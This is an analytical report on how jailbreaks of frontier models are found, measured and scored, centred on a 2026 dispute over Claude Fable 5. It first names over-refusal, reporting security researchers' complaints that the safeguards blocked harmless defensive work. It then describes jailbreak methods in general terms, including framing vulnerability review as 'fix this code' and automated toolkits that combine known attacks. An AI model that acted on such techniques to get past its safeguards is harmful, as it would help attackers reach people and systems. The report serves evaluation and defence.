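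## The view that public attackers find what professionals miss

People who break a released model on their own initiative don't need an executive's permission to publish what they find. They also outnumber a company's testers, choose their own targets and can keep going for as long as the model is available. They very likely find some things the professionals missed, but it is harder to say how many of their discoveries are new and how many are dangerous.

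Within days of Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a well-known jailbreaker claimed to have broken the model, and Amazon reported a separate jailbreak to the US government. Amazon's report led to the export controls.

### Why a crowd might find more

Suppose 10,000 people each spend 15 minutes trying to jailbreak a new model on the day it comes out. Together they put in 2,500 hours, which would take ten professional testers more than six working weeks at eight hours a day. A crowd of this size is plausible. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million people had access, only one in 10,000 would have to try.

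Many of those hours would produce nothing new, because most people would start with a trick they had seen online. If 10,000 people paste in the same prompt, they test only one idea, though the repetition can expose an attack that rarely works. A crowd is more valuable for its variety, since it includes people who speak languages that no tester on the project knows, people with unusual jobs, and a few specialists as good as any professional.

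Professionals usually work from a brief. For Fable 5, Anthropic wrote realistic hacking tasks, such as developing ransomware or compromising a target system, and asked outside firms to get the model to complete them. It chose tasks that weaker models could usually complete, so that if Fable 5 failed, the reason would be its safeguards and not a lack of skill. This design is sensible, but testers who follow such a brief closely will spend little time on requests that look harmless, and one such request caused most of the trouble after the launch.

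Contest rules can restrict testers further. In the bug bounty for Fable 5's safeguards, entrants had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks. They also couldn't rewind a conversation once the safeguards had blocked it. API customers faced neither restriction after the launch.

Techniques also spread between attackers and carry over from old models to new ones. 0DIN, a security company that keeps a catalogue of jailbreaks, reported that 11 techniques already in the catalogue worked on Fable 5 within hours of its release. The company has products to sell, and its count is hard to interpret without knowing what it counted as a working jailbreak. Before the launch, one of Anthropic's outside partners had tried 30 public jailbreaks, and none of them got Fable 5 to answer a harmful request about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits or evading defences. Both results could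 be right if 0DIN's techniques produced other kinds of answer or weren't among the partner's 30.

### What public attackers want

Most people who try a jailbreak are probably just curious. Someone might copy a prompt from a friend, get the model to write a rude poem and then move on. Few will report anything, so the company has to notice the pattern itself.

Others run into failures while doing their jobs. When Fable 5 came out, security researchers complained that it refused harmless requests. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that it rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post", according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. Another researcher, Matt Suiche, found that asking for secure code set off the safeguards. Anthropic had warned that the safeguards would block some harmless requests, and reported at launch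 that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average includes many people who never mention security, so the rate could be far higher for someone who works on it all day.

Pliny the Liberator is the pseudonym of a hacker known for jailbreaking AI models and announcing the results on X. The name, and Pliny's habit of describing a jailbroken model as "liberated", suggest a belief that the restrictions shouldn't be there, though Pliny is presumably also motivated by reputation. A jailbreaker who wants attention has to be quick, and has little reason to spend a week checking whether the answers would really help a criminal. The company that made the model would prefer to find that they wouldn't.

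A jailbreaker may also announce a universal jailbreak and withhold the method. Withholding it can be responsible, since a published method would help criminals until the company blocked it. But outsiders can't tell a real discovery from a boast unless the company or an independent tester has seen it work, so the announcement is weak evidence by itself.

Criminals don't benefit from publicising their jailbreaks. If a ransomware gang found one that saved it $10,000 worth of programming a week, publishing the method would end that saving as soon as the company fixed the flaw. Anthropic expected people who could make money from cyberattacks to try to get around Fable 5's safeguards. It began keeping business customers' data for 30 days, partly so that its staff could look for new jailbreaks and for attacks spread over many separate requests.

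It is much harder to establish how often criminals succeed. Shortly after the launch, Anthropic reviewed recent use of Fable 5 and found no evidence that anyone had got genuinely dangerous material past its safeguards. This is mildly reassuring, but the model had been available for only a few days, and reviewers can miss an attack that looks like ordinary work. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks described such safeguards to SC Media as "speed bumps rather than barricades". He thought they were unlikely to stop attackers with enough time, money and motivation.

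A criminal also has to decide whether a jailbreak is worth the effort. If an older model will write the same phishing email without a jailbreak, jailbreaking Fable 5 to get it wastes time. The criminals who gain most are those who need something that only the newest model can do, and they are probably a small and skilled group.

### What professionals found before the launch

Fable 5's safeguards against hacking worked in two stages. An automatic probe screened all conversations using the model's internal activity and passed anything suspicious to a classifier, which helped determine whether to block it.

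Anthropic's own documents show that the 1,000 hours of testing it advertised for these safeguards refers to an external bug bounty, although CyberScoop attributed the time to internal and external red teams. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), members of the public had made about 100,000 attempts by 5 June in a competition run with Gray Swan, which Anthropic estimated to be roughly 1,000 hours of effort. All testers, including internal teams, private firms and government bodies, spent "thousands of hours" in total.

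The entrants made 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours, an average of 36 seconds each, so many were probably quick variations on earlier ones. They found no universal jailbreak and only two task-specific ones, both for the simpler tasks in the set.

But the public competition used Opus 4.8, with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. Only vetted participants in a private competition could attack Fable 5 itself, and none of their 2,000 submissions succeeded. Anthropic then continued the private work as hourly-paid testing, partly because the task was so difficult that people might otherwise have given up. The widely quoted 1,000 hours are therefore fairly good evidence about the design of the safeguards, but weaker evidence about the product that went on sale.

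Expert testers did better. UK AISI received the final version of Fable 5's safeguards shortly before launch. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but they could not get it to complete a long one reliably. AISI warned against using these times to measure the safeguards' strength, because it had been adapting its methods to a new kind of test.

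Outside firms, which mostly tested Opus 4.8 with Fable-like safeguards, had mixed results. Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting an attack it had developed on an earlier version, and got the model to exploit a vulnerability in Firefox. The firm 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware and failed. ALICE completed none of its tasks but found the safeguards inconsistent on borderline requests that could help either attackers or defenders.

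AISI was still testing when Anthropic released the model on 9 June. Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but had not promised they would be perfect. It planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public.

### Pliny's announcement

Shortly after the launch, Pliny announced on X that they had "liberated" Fable 5 using several AI agents together. They posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. They also published what they said was the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model before a user types anything.

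SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic denied this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. After examining the screenshots, the company concluded that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the answers. Opus 4.8 may have written them, since it takes over when the classifiers flag a request. Anthropic said the answers from Fable 5 contained only general information that was already public.

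The two sides also defined "jailbreak" differently. Anthropic said a true jailbreak must get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. In its view, Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it had refused, which people can do with nearly all language models. The separate classifiers were still working.

But trained refusals are also safeguards. If Fable 5 refused a question and Pliny then got it to answer, that was a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, even if the answer was easy to find elsewhere. Anthropic's reply is a good argument that the jailbreak was harmless, but a weaker one that it didn't happen. The system prompt matters less, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

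Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, wrote that someone had bypassed the restriction on using Fable 5 for cyberattacks. If Anthropic described Pliny's screenshots correctly, they don't support such a strong conclusion. But Anthropic holds the usage records and has a commercial interest in the answer, so its denial isn't independent evidence. An outside tester who could see both the prompts and the records would have been more convincing than either Pliny or Anthropic.

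### Amazon's report and the export controls

The US government acted because of a different jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called officials to share the researchers' report, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

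Officials acted partly out of fear of jailbreaks, but Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that they were also worried about unauthorised access from China, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the model.

On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A company source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and, without explaining the threat in detail, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted version for trusted partners. Just after 5.20 p.m., Anthropic received a letter placing both models under export controls, which barred it from giving access to foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone, and Fable 5 was offline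 by about 10 p.m.

The public had therefore been able to use the model for less than four days, and had barely benefited from unlimited time, one of its main advantages over professionals.

### How serious the finding was

Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon. Her assessment, *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, describes how the researchers asked the models to review software with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted others. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

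Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work. Programmers need to find a bug, fix it and check that the fix works, and an AI model that can't help with that is much less useful. She suggested printing "fix this code" on the front of a T-shirt and "this shirt is a munition" on the back, in the style of 1990s protests.

Moussouris's review warrants some caution because Anthropic chose her, but she said the company wasn't paying her, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). She also sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter asking the government to "Free Fable". Moussouris acknowledged that these experts hadn't read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence of their opinion of the export controls than of their knowledge of the jailbreak.

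Anthropic later tested how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

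This is strong evidence that the examples in the report were harmless, but weaker evidence about the technique. Researchers who use known or planted vulnerabilities can't learn whether the same request would reveal a vulnerability that only Fable 5 can find. To settle that, someone would have to try the technique on difficult, unfamiliar software and compare the results with those of weaker models.

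Officials were more worried about what the model might be able to do without its safeguards. One told Axios that the government didn't consider other companies' models a national security threat because they weren't as capable as Mythos. A small flaw in the safeguards matters more when the model is more dangerous, and officials had only a day or so to judge how serious this one was. A source familiar with their thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the finding as isolated when it could have fixed the flaw or paused access, and called the company "overly confident".

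Two parts of the government seem to have reached different conclusions about the safeguards. AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks*, a short summary of a WIRED report, states that the National Security Agency decided people could disable them and reach restricted abilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The summary gives no details of the agency's tests. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined the original safeguards and their replacements and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The two conclusions don't quite contradict each other, since a very strong safeguard can still fail against a very good attacker.

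Politics makes the government's reaction an even less reliable guide to how serious the jailbreak was. Senator Mark Warner said the administration was openly hostile to Anthropic, and questioned whether objective security concerns had driven the decision.

### The demand to block every jailbreak

According to AInauten's summary, Trump administration officials wanted Anthropic to release Fable 5 again only if nobody could jailbreak it. No company knows how to meet that standard. When Anthropic launched the model, it wrote that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was probably impossible, and that it suspected no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant even to narrower ones.

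Testing couldn't prove that a company had met the standard anyway. Suppose testers make 100,000 independent attempts and every one fails. If each attempt has the same small chance *p* of success, the highest value of *p* that is still reasonably consistent with this result at the 95% level comes from

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives a *p* of about three in 100,000. That sounds tiny, but if the public then makes 10 million similar attempts, about 300 could succeed, even before anyone has a new idea.

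A company can always block more jailbreaks by blocking more content overall. Anthropic does this to some extent by setting its classifiers to reject many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin". Similarly, a museum whose chatbot guards the answer to a riddle could also block hints. A child who extracted a hint would then get past the safeguard without learning the answer.

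Anthropic classified Amazon's technique as a minor jailbreak, meaning one that reaches into the safety margin but not the dangerous material beyond it. The distinction is useful, but a company could use it to play down almost any embarrassing bypass. Outsiders can check the claim only if the company has said in advance where the margin ends. In early July, after the dispute, Anthropic published a detailed list of what it did and didn't intend to block. It also drafted a severity scale with other companies.

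### How Fable 5 came back

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report and says it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases the model may provide some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

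Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was too pessimistic about blocking it but seems to have been right about the effect on defenders. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. After the model returned, Moussouris complained about "trigger-happy guardrails" that stopped defenders from finding bugs that attackers could still find.

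A classifier aimed at one technique does not make a model impossible to jailbreak, so the government must have dropped that demand or never fully insisted on it. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, to notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. An Axios report quoted by Willison (2026) had suggested that the dispute might end this way. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that it could come down to an improvement in attitude, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

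Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Users had gone without Fable 5 for closer to three weeks than the two in the headline, counting from the evening of 12 June.

### Missed, or judged minor

AISI got harmful answers about hacking out of Fable 5 before the public could use it. Pliny's screenshots came later and, if Anthropic is right about them, contained less dangerous material. Professionals had already found and reported a quick jailbreak, and Anthropic had decided that the safeguards were still good enough for release.

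That decision can be criticised because AISI's testers were making progress and hadn't finished. Three days after the launch, Anthropic said that every potential jailbreak disclosed to it was either benign or a minor finding that gave attackers no Mythos-specific help. This is hard to reconcile with AISI's report of several steps in a malicious task, unless Anthropic meant that weaker models could have carried out the same steps. The system card gave a more worrying picture than Anthropic's statement did.

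Amazon's technique is a better candidate for something Anthropic's testers missed. Anthropic built a classifier for it only after receiving the report, and described nothing quite like it in its account of the earlier tests. But ALICE had already noticed inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, so the general weakness was known even if this way of exploiting it wasn't. Anthropic's testers, who were looking for ransomware, may even have seen Fable 5 repair insecure code and not considered it a problem, since the company later listed fixing simple vulnerabilities as a permitted use.

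Amazon's researchers were professionals, and according to Moussouris they had also tested Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to trusted partners. Anthropic doesn't describe them as testers it had engaged, so their work falls somewhere between red-teaming and a public attack. The episode is much stronger evidence that a company's chosen testers can miss things than that thousands of hobbyists will find what those testers miss.

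Fable 5's ordinary users did contribute evidence about excessive caution. A professional hired to break a safeguard succeeds when it lets something harmful through and may not care how often it blocks a blog post, but customers care a great deal. Their complaints didn't expose a danger, though a security researcher who can't use the safest model may well switch to one with weaker protections.

Only Anthropic could repair the model by training the new classifier, although the government and Amazon helped it review the evidence. Public attackers therefore depend on the company to take their findings seriously, much as an internal red team depends on its executives. A student with the same discovery would have had more trouble getting anyone to read it than Amazon, which could call senior officials.

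Anthropic has since made it easier to report jailbreaks. It announced a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock, and invited security researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a programme on HackerOne. People who would otherwise have posted their jailbreaks online, or kept quiet about them, now have an authorised way to report them.

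## How long experts need, and what crowds find

The Fable 5 dispute was one case, and both sides stood to gain from their version of it. To judge whether professional testers usually keep pace with public attackers, it would help to know how much effort an expert needs to find a flaw, whether professionals find flaws before the public does, how serious the remaining flaws are, and how soon companies fix known ones.

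Each of these measures can mislead by itself. Suppose experts need 100 hours to jailbreak a chatbot, up from ten a year ago. That is progress, but the public may still find a jailbreak if it spends 50,000 hours attacking the chatbot in its first week. A company could also find every flaw first and fix none of them, or rush to block a jailbreak that produces only mildly offensive text.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

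The best-known figures on how much effort jailbreaks take come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the British government published in December 2025. AISI's testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined. The jailbroken models gave forbidden information about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

Jailbreaks became harder to find in at least one comparison. AISI timed how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. It took 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one, roughly a 40-fold increase.

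The expert succeeded once an attack got the model to comply with a high proportion of the harmful requests its developer had trained it to refuse. The attacks on the two systems worked about equally well, so the later safeguards delayed the expert but didn't make the final attack much weaker. AISI points out in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that such compliance may be a poor guide to risk, because it doesn't measure whether the answers were correct or whether a novice could use them.

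The expert also spent the 10 minutes on the earlier system finding and applying a weakness that was already public, but had to invent a new attack for the later one. If the earlier system's developer had fixed that weakness, the expert might have needed two hours instead of 10 minutes, and the 40-fold increase would have been about fourfold. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from fixing a publicly known weakness, which is a real improvement but much easier to make than the 40-fold figure suggests.

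The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the change as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That wording suggests a trend, but the ratio comes from only two measurements. AISI describes the systems only as two leading ones, and another pair could have given a very different ratio. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems in AISI's tests.

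Biological misuse is also one of the most heavily defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the AI research nonprofit FAR.AI, the speaker describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Companies have spent a lot of money on classifiers for biology, which may do nothing to stop requests for help with fraud. Biology may also be easier to defend, because blocking detailed questions about dangerous viruses annoys far fewer customers than blocking questions about computer code would.

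Safeguards don't automatically improve as models become more capable. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attacks in the public contest it ran with Gray Swan. Differences in test scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much work its developer puts into them. The 40-fold rise is good evidence that a determined company can make an expert's job much harder, but it doesn't show that most companies have done so.

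### What AISI found in 2026

AISI's later results are less encouraging. It tested GPT-5.6's safeguards over several rounds, and OpenAI improved them after each one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The model seemed about as good at hacking with these jailbreaks as without them.

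Comparing those hours with the seven hours of the earlier test doesn't show whether defenders had made progress. The earlier test was about biology, and in the later one AISI's testers had an unusually detailed view of OpenAI's defences, including the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations. Their tools had improved too. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so an expert may now get much more done in an hour. The safeguards could have become stronger while the time needed to break them stayed the same.

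Contractors had a harder time with Claude Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic, Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get working exploits from the model. It found no universal jailbreak. 10a Labs tried more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon.

Different people tested Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 with different kinds of access, so these results don't show that Fable 5.1 is better defended. The results also depend heavily on the tester, and Anthropic or OpenAI could get a more impressive number by hiring a slower expert. A better comparison would give the same team the same access and hours with each model, then repeat the test with another team.

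### Prices instead of hours

In July 2026 FAR.AI tried something close to that, but measured effort in money. Its researchers built a toolkit that automatically combined known jailbreak techniques, then ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They calculated how much an attacker using the toolkit would spend before finding a universal jailbreak, which they defined as one that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

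Developing an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every subject the researchers tested cost $58, and an attack for cybersecurity alone cost $24. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the GPT-5.6 models, and estimated that finding one with their toolkit would cost more than $14,000, over 240 times the cost for Grok 4.5.

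AISI, however, had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round. Both results can be right because the FAR.AI figures describe a low-effort attacker using known techniques, while AISI used experts who could invent new ones. An expert charging $200 an hour for ten hours would cost $2,000, well below $14,000. FAR.AI likewise says its figures measure how hard an attack is to find with its toolkit, not what anyone would pay for one.

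The leaderboard is more useful for comparing models than for judging how safe any of them is. The comparison matters because an attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can try Grok next. A large improvement in the best safeguards may therefore do little to stop an attacker who only needs a fairly capable model.

### Vetted experts and an open crowd

Companies can also measure effort by inviting many people to attack the same defence and adding up their hours. Anthropic did this twice with its Constitutional Classifiers and reported both results in early 2025.

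The earlier test was a bounty for invited participants. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over about two months trying to get a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get answers to all ten, but nobody found one.

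Anthropic then put a public demonstration online for a week in February 2025. It had eight levels, each with a forbidden question related to chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total.

| | Vetted bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
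| Estimated hours | More than 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| Hours per participant | About 16 | About 11 |
| Payment | Up to $15,000 offered for a universal jailbreak | $55,000 paid in total |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |
| Hours per universal jailbreak | More than 3,000, with none found | About 3,700 |

The open crowd succeeded once and the vetted experts never did, but they attacked different systems. The bounty used a prototype that was hardly fit for ordinary customers, because it refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power. Anthropic then made the classifiers more practical. In its own evaluation, the newer design refused only 0.38 percentage points more ordinary requests than a model without classifiers, and used 23.7% more computing power. A defence that blocks fewer harmless requests may also let more harmful ones through, so the public may have had the easier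 target.

The difference could also be luck. Suppose people find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of one every 3,700 hours. The chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is then

e^(−3,000/3,700) ≈ 0.44.

Even if the vetted group had been exactly as good as the crowd and had attacked the same system, it would have had a 44% chance of finding no universal jailbreak. The crowd's single success also gives only a rough estimate of the rate, with a 95% confidence interval running from one universal jailbreak every 660 hours to one every 146,000 hours.

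A more recent result has the same problem. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites a test of Anthropic's defences that produced no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. At the rate universal jailbreaks were found in the public demonstration, a test of that length would produce none about 63% of the time, even if the defences had not improved.

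The public competition on Fable 5's safeguards was even shorter, at about 1,000 hours. If participants had found universal jailbreaks at the same rate, they would have found none about 76% of the time.

The crowd's 3,700 hours include the time of everyone who failed or gave up, while the seven hours in AISI's separate test are what one expert needed to succeed, so the two figures don't conflict. The person who found the universal jailbreak in the demonstration spent far less than 3,700 hours on it, because the demonstration lasted only 168. Hours per success are a sensible way to estimate what a crowd of a given size will find, but a poor guide to how long the best attacker will need to break a model.

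AISI's record also suggests that a company shouldn't be much reassured when nobody wins its bounty. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system covered by its 2025 report, including several protected by classifiers. Its testers had better access than most bounty hunters and could try again after each repair. A bounty with no winner is therefore decent evidence that the defence will stop most hobbyists for a while, but much weaker evidence that it will stop a small, skilled team with time and a good reason to continue.

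### Who finds a flaw first

A company could check whether its testers were ahead of the public by collecting the jailbreaks that outsiders reported or posted after a launch and counting how many its testers had already found. If outsiders found 50 and the testers already knew about 40 of them, the testers would have caught 80%. The company would also need to count the serious ones separately, because the ten missed jailbreaks could matter more than the other 40 if they produced instructions for making poison. Companies seldom publish the data outsiders would need to calculate this.

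The existing evidence comes from individual cases. In AISI's ten-minute jailbreak, the public was clearly ahead, because the weakness was already known when AISI's expert started. The developer's own testers had either missed it or failed to get it fixed. The seven-hour jailbreak is more favourable to professionals, because AISI had to create an attack that wasn't already public.

Four private red-teaming organisations spent more than a month attacking GPT-5.6's safeguards before launch, looking for universal jailbreaks. They could see the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' decisions as they worked. OpenAI reports that it mitigated all of their findings before release, as professional testing is meant to allow, so people who began attacking the model on launch day could not use those weaknesses. But AISI, which had also reported jailbreaks, expected further testing to find similar ones.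 OpenAI continued external testing after the launch.

Whether professionals or the public find a jailbreak first may depend on the subject. The *State of Jailbreaks* speaker describes models that look robust in their system cards until people on Twitter start posting toxic answers from them. The system cards and the posts can both be accurate if the company's testers concentrated on biological weapons and the public asked for insults. Professionals are most likely to be ahead on the few subjects that companies consider catastrophic, because companies assign them to those subjects. Amateurs have a good chance of finding jailbreaks first on everything else.

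### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Jailbreak counts are useful only if people agree on which jailbreaks matter. In the Trajectory Labs test of Fable 5.1, for example, the testers reported 11 possible breaks, and Anthropic reviewed the transcripts. In one case, the model had found and repaired a vulnerability, which the company permits. In the other ten, it had answered requests that were each harmless enough for Anthropic's policy to allow. Four of those ten sessions led to a working exploit, but only because the testers also used a second, less capable model for the critical steps.

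The same 74 hours of work therefore yielded eleven, ten, four or no jailbreaks, depending on the counting rule. Anthropic used the rule that gave none. That choice would be reasonable if the weaker model could have produced comparable results by itself, as Anthropic expects, but a company that assesses its own work should have to explain which rule it used.

After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic published a draft scale that would make these judgements more consistent. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational only) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

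A jailbreak gets a score for each of four things:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available. It gets the highest score, 4, if the model produces work at the level of a human expert, or makes experts much faster, and misuse would have severe consequences.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
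- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack. The score is high if it works on the first or second try and low if it takes skilled prompting and many retries.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A method that is already public gets full marks, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted tester has kept secret, can score 0.

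The total of the four scores determines the provisional level, which the company can raise but not lower. It might raise the level if the jailbreak produced something especially dangerous, if no fix was likely soon, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another known weakness.

Suppose a student discovers that an odd sentence makes a model write attacks on old online-shop software, and posts it on a popular forum. The jailbreak gets full marks for discoverability because it is public. It scores highly for ease of weaponisation because it works first time, even for people who have never used a chatbot, and for breadth because it works on many kinds of flaw. But free hacking tools already contain the same attacks, so the capability gain is 0. Under Anthropic's rules, that makes the jailbreak CJS-0 regardless of its other scores.

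If the same sentence instead produced attacks on current software that only the best human experts could match, the capability gain would be 4. The jailbreak would then resemble Anthropic's description of a critical one, which is easy to find, easy to use and universal, and works on a model that gives attackers a lot of extra help.

Anthropic illustrates the point with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover it before anyone else could, that would have been serious. The same behaviour would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

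This is a sensible way to treat information that is already public, but an attacker's available tools also include other companies' AI models. If a rival's model can do the same work and can be jailbroken for $58, a jailbreak of a well-defended model gives the attacker little that is new, and its score could fall. The lower score may accurately reflect the added danger, but it also means that one company's carelessness can make another company's failures look less serious.

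CNAS had suggested a slightly different scale a few days before Anthropic's. Like Anthropic's, it would consider how widely a jailbreak works, how dangerous the results are and how easily it could spread. But it would rate depth separately, based on whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or a long task that an agent carries out by itself. This would have been useful for Fable 5, since AISI had a jailbreak for single answers within hours but took days to extend it to long agent tasks.

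Serious hacking usually takes many steps, and OpenAI estimates that an attacker needs dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model to get meaningful help. If each of 100 exchanges needed its own jailbreak, and each jailbreak took ten minutes to find, the attacker would need nearly 17 hours for jailbreaking alone. One universal jailbreak could remove almost all of that time, which is why OpenAI worries much less about jailbreaks that work on a single task.

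CNAS also proposed that CAISI (the US testing centre) and the National Security Agency do the scoring instead of the company. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess the risk. This would guard better against companies scoring themselves generously than a rule that scores can only go up. The government would need a testing centre with enough staff and independence to do this, which CAISI's later troubles make harder.

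Anthropic used its scale in September 2026, when it reported that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5. This is good news, but it doesn't rule out jailbreaks rated high, only one level less serious. A count of known jailbreaks at each level would be more informative, particularly if the company also listed how many it had fixed.

### How soon companies fix what they know

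Finding a flaw before anyone else does little good if the company leaves it in the next model. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets people download its models, appears to have left a publicly known jailbreak unfixed in a later model.

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI in May 2026. They asked it for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, so it would have received a perfect score on a test that went no further.

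They then tried a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It succeeded on V4-Pro in 100% of cases without any changes, and took about 15 minutes of effort. The researchers also developed two attacks of their own, which took about 45 and 150 minutes and each succeeded 99.6% of the time.

The jailbroken model was still nearly as good at biology, chemistry and coding as before, so the attack did not reduce the risk by making the model less capable. Struppek and colleagues concluded that any changes DeepSeek had made to the safeguards had not fixed a publicly known weakness. One DeepSeek employee could have discovered this in 15 minutes before release.

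The researchers attacked the model through DeepSeek's own online service. The company can still protect that service, for example by adding a classifier, but it can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded. People who run their own copy may not need a jailbreak, though, because basic techniques can cheaply remove a downloaded model's trained refusals, according to AISI. The unrepaired jailbreak is therefore most useful to the many people who lack the equipment or skill to run such a large model themselves.

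Some companies retest known attacks. OpenAI tried jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-5.6, it worked to reproduce and mitigate the jailbreaks that AISI had reported. OpenAI's best automated attack on GPT-5.6 succeeded on 10% of hacking tasks at first and on none after further mitigations. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic's contractors Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs repeated tasks from earlier models. This is a useful check on whether the defences have weakened, but repeating a task with new attacks isn't the same as repeating the old attack.

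Retesting old jailbreaks takes much less work than finding new ones. A company with 500 old jailbreaks could have a program try each one 100 times on a new model, and the resulting 50,000 attempts are within the range of an ordinary test. Retesting would still miss some jailbreaks that work again after a small change of wording. But a company that doesn't retest lets any attacker start with the old jailbreaks that still work, and creative experts finding new ones doesn't make up for that.

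Repair times vary widely. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities that the US testing centre found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. Anthropic had a new classifier ready for Amazon's technique within 18 days of the US government's order. Fable 5 was offline for nearly all of that time, so attackers had little chance to use the technique while Anthropic worked on it. For a model that stays online, the important period runs from when an attacker learns the method to when it stops working, and the company may not know when that period began.

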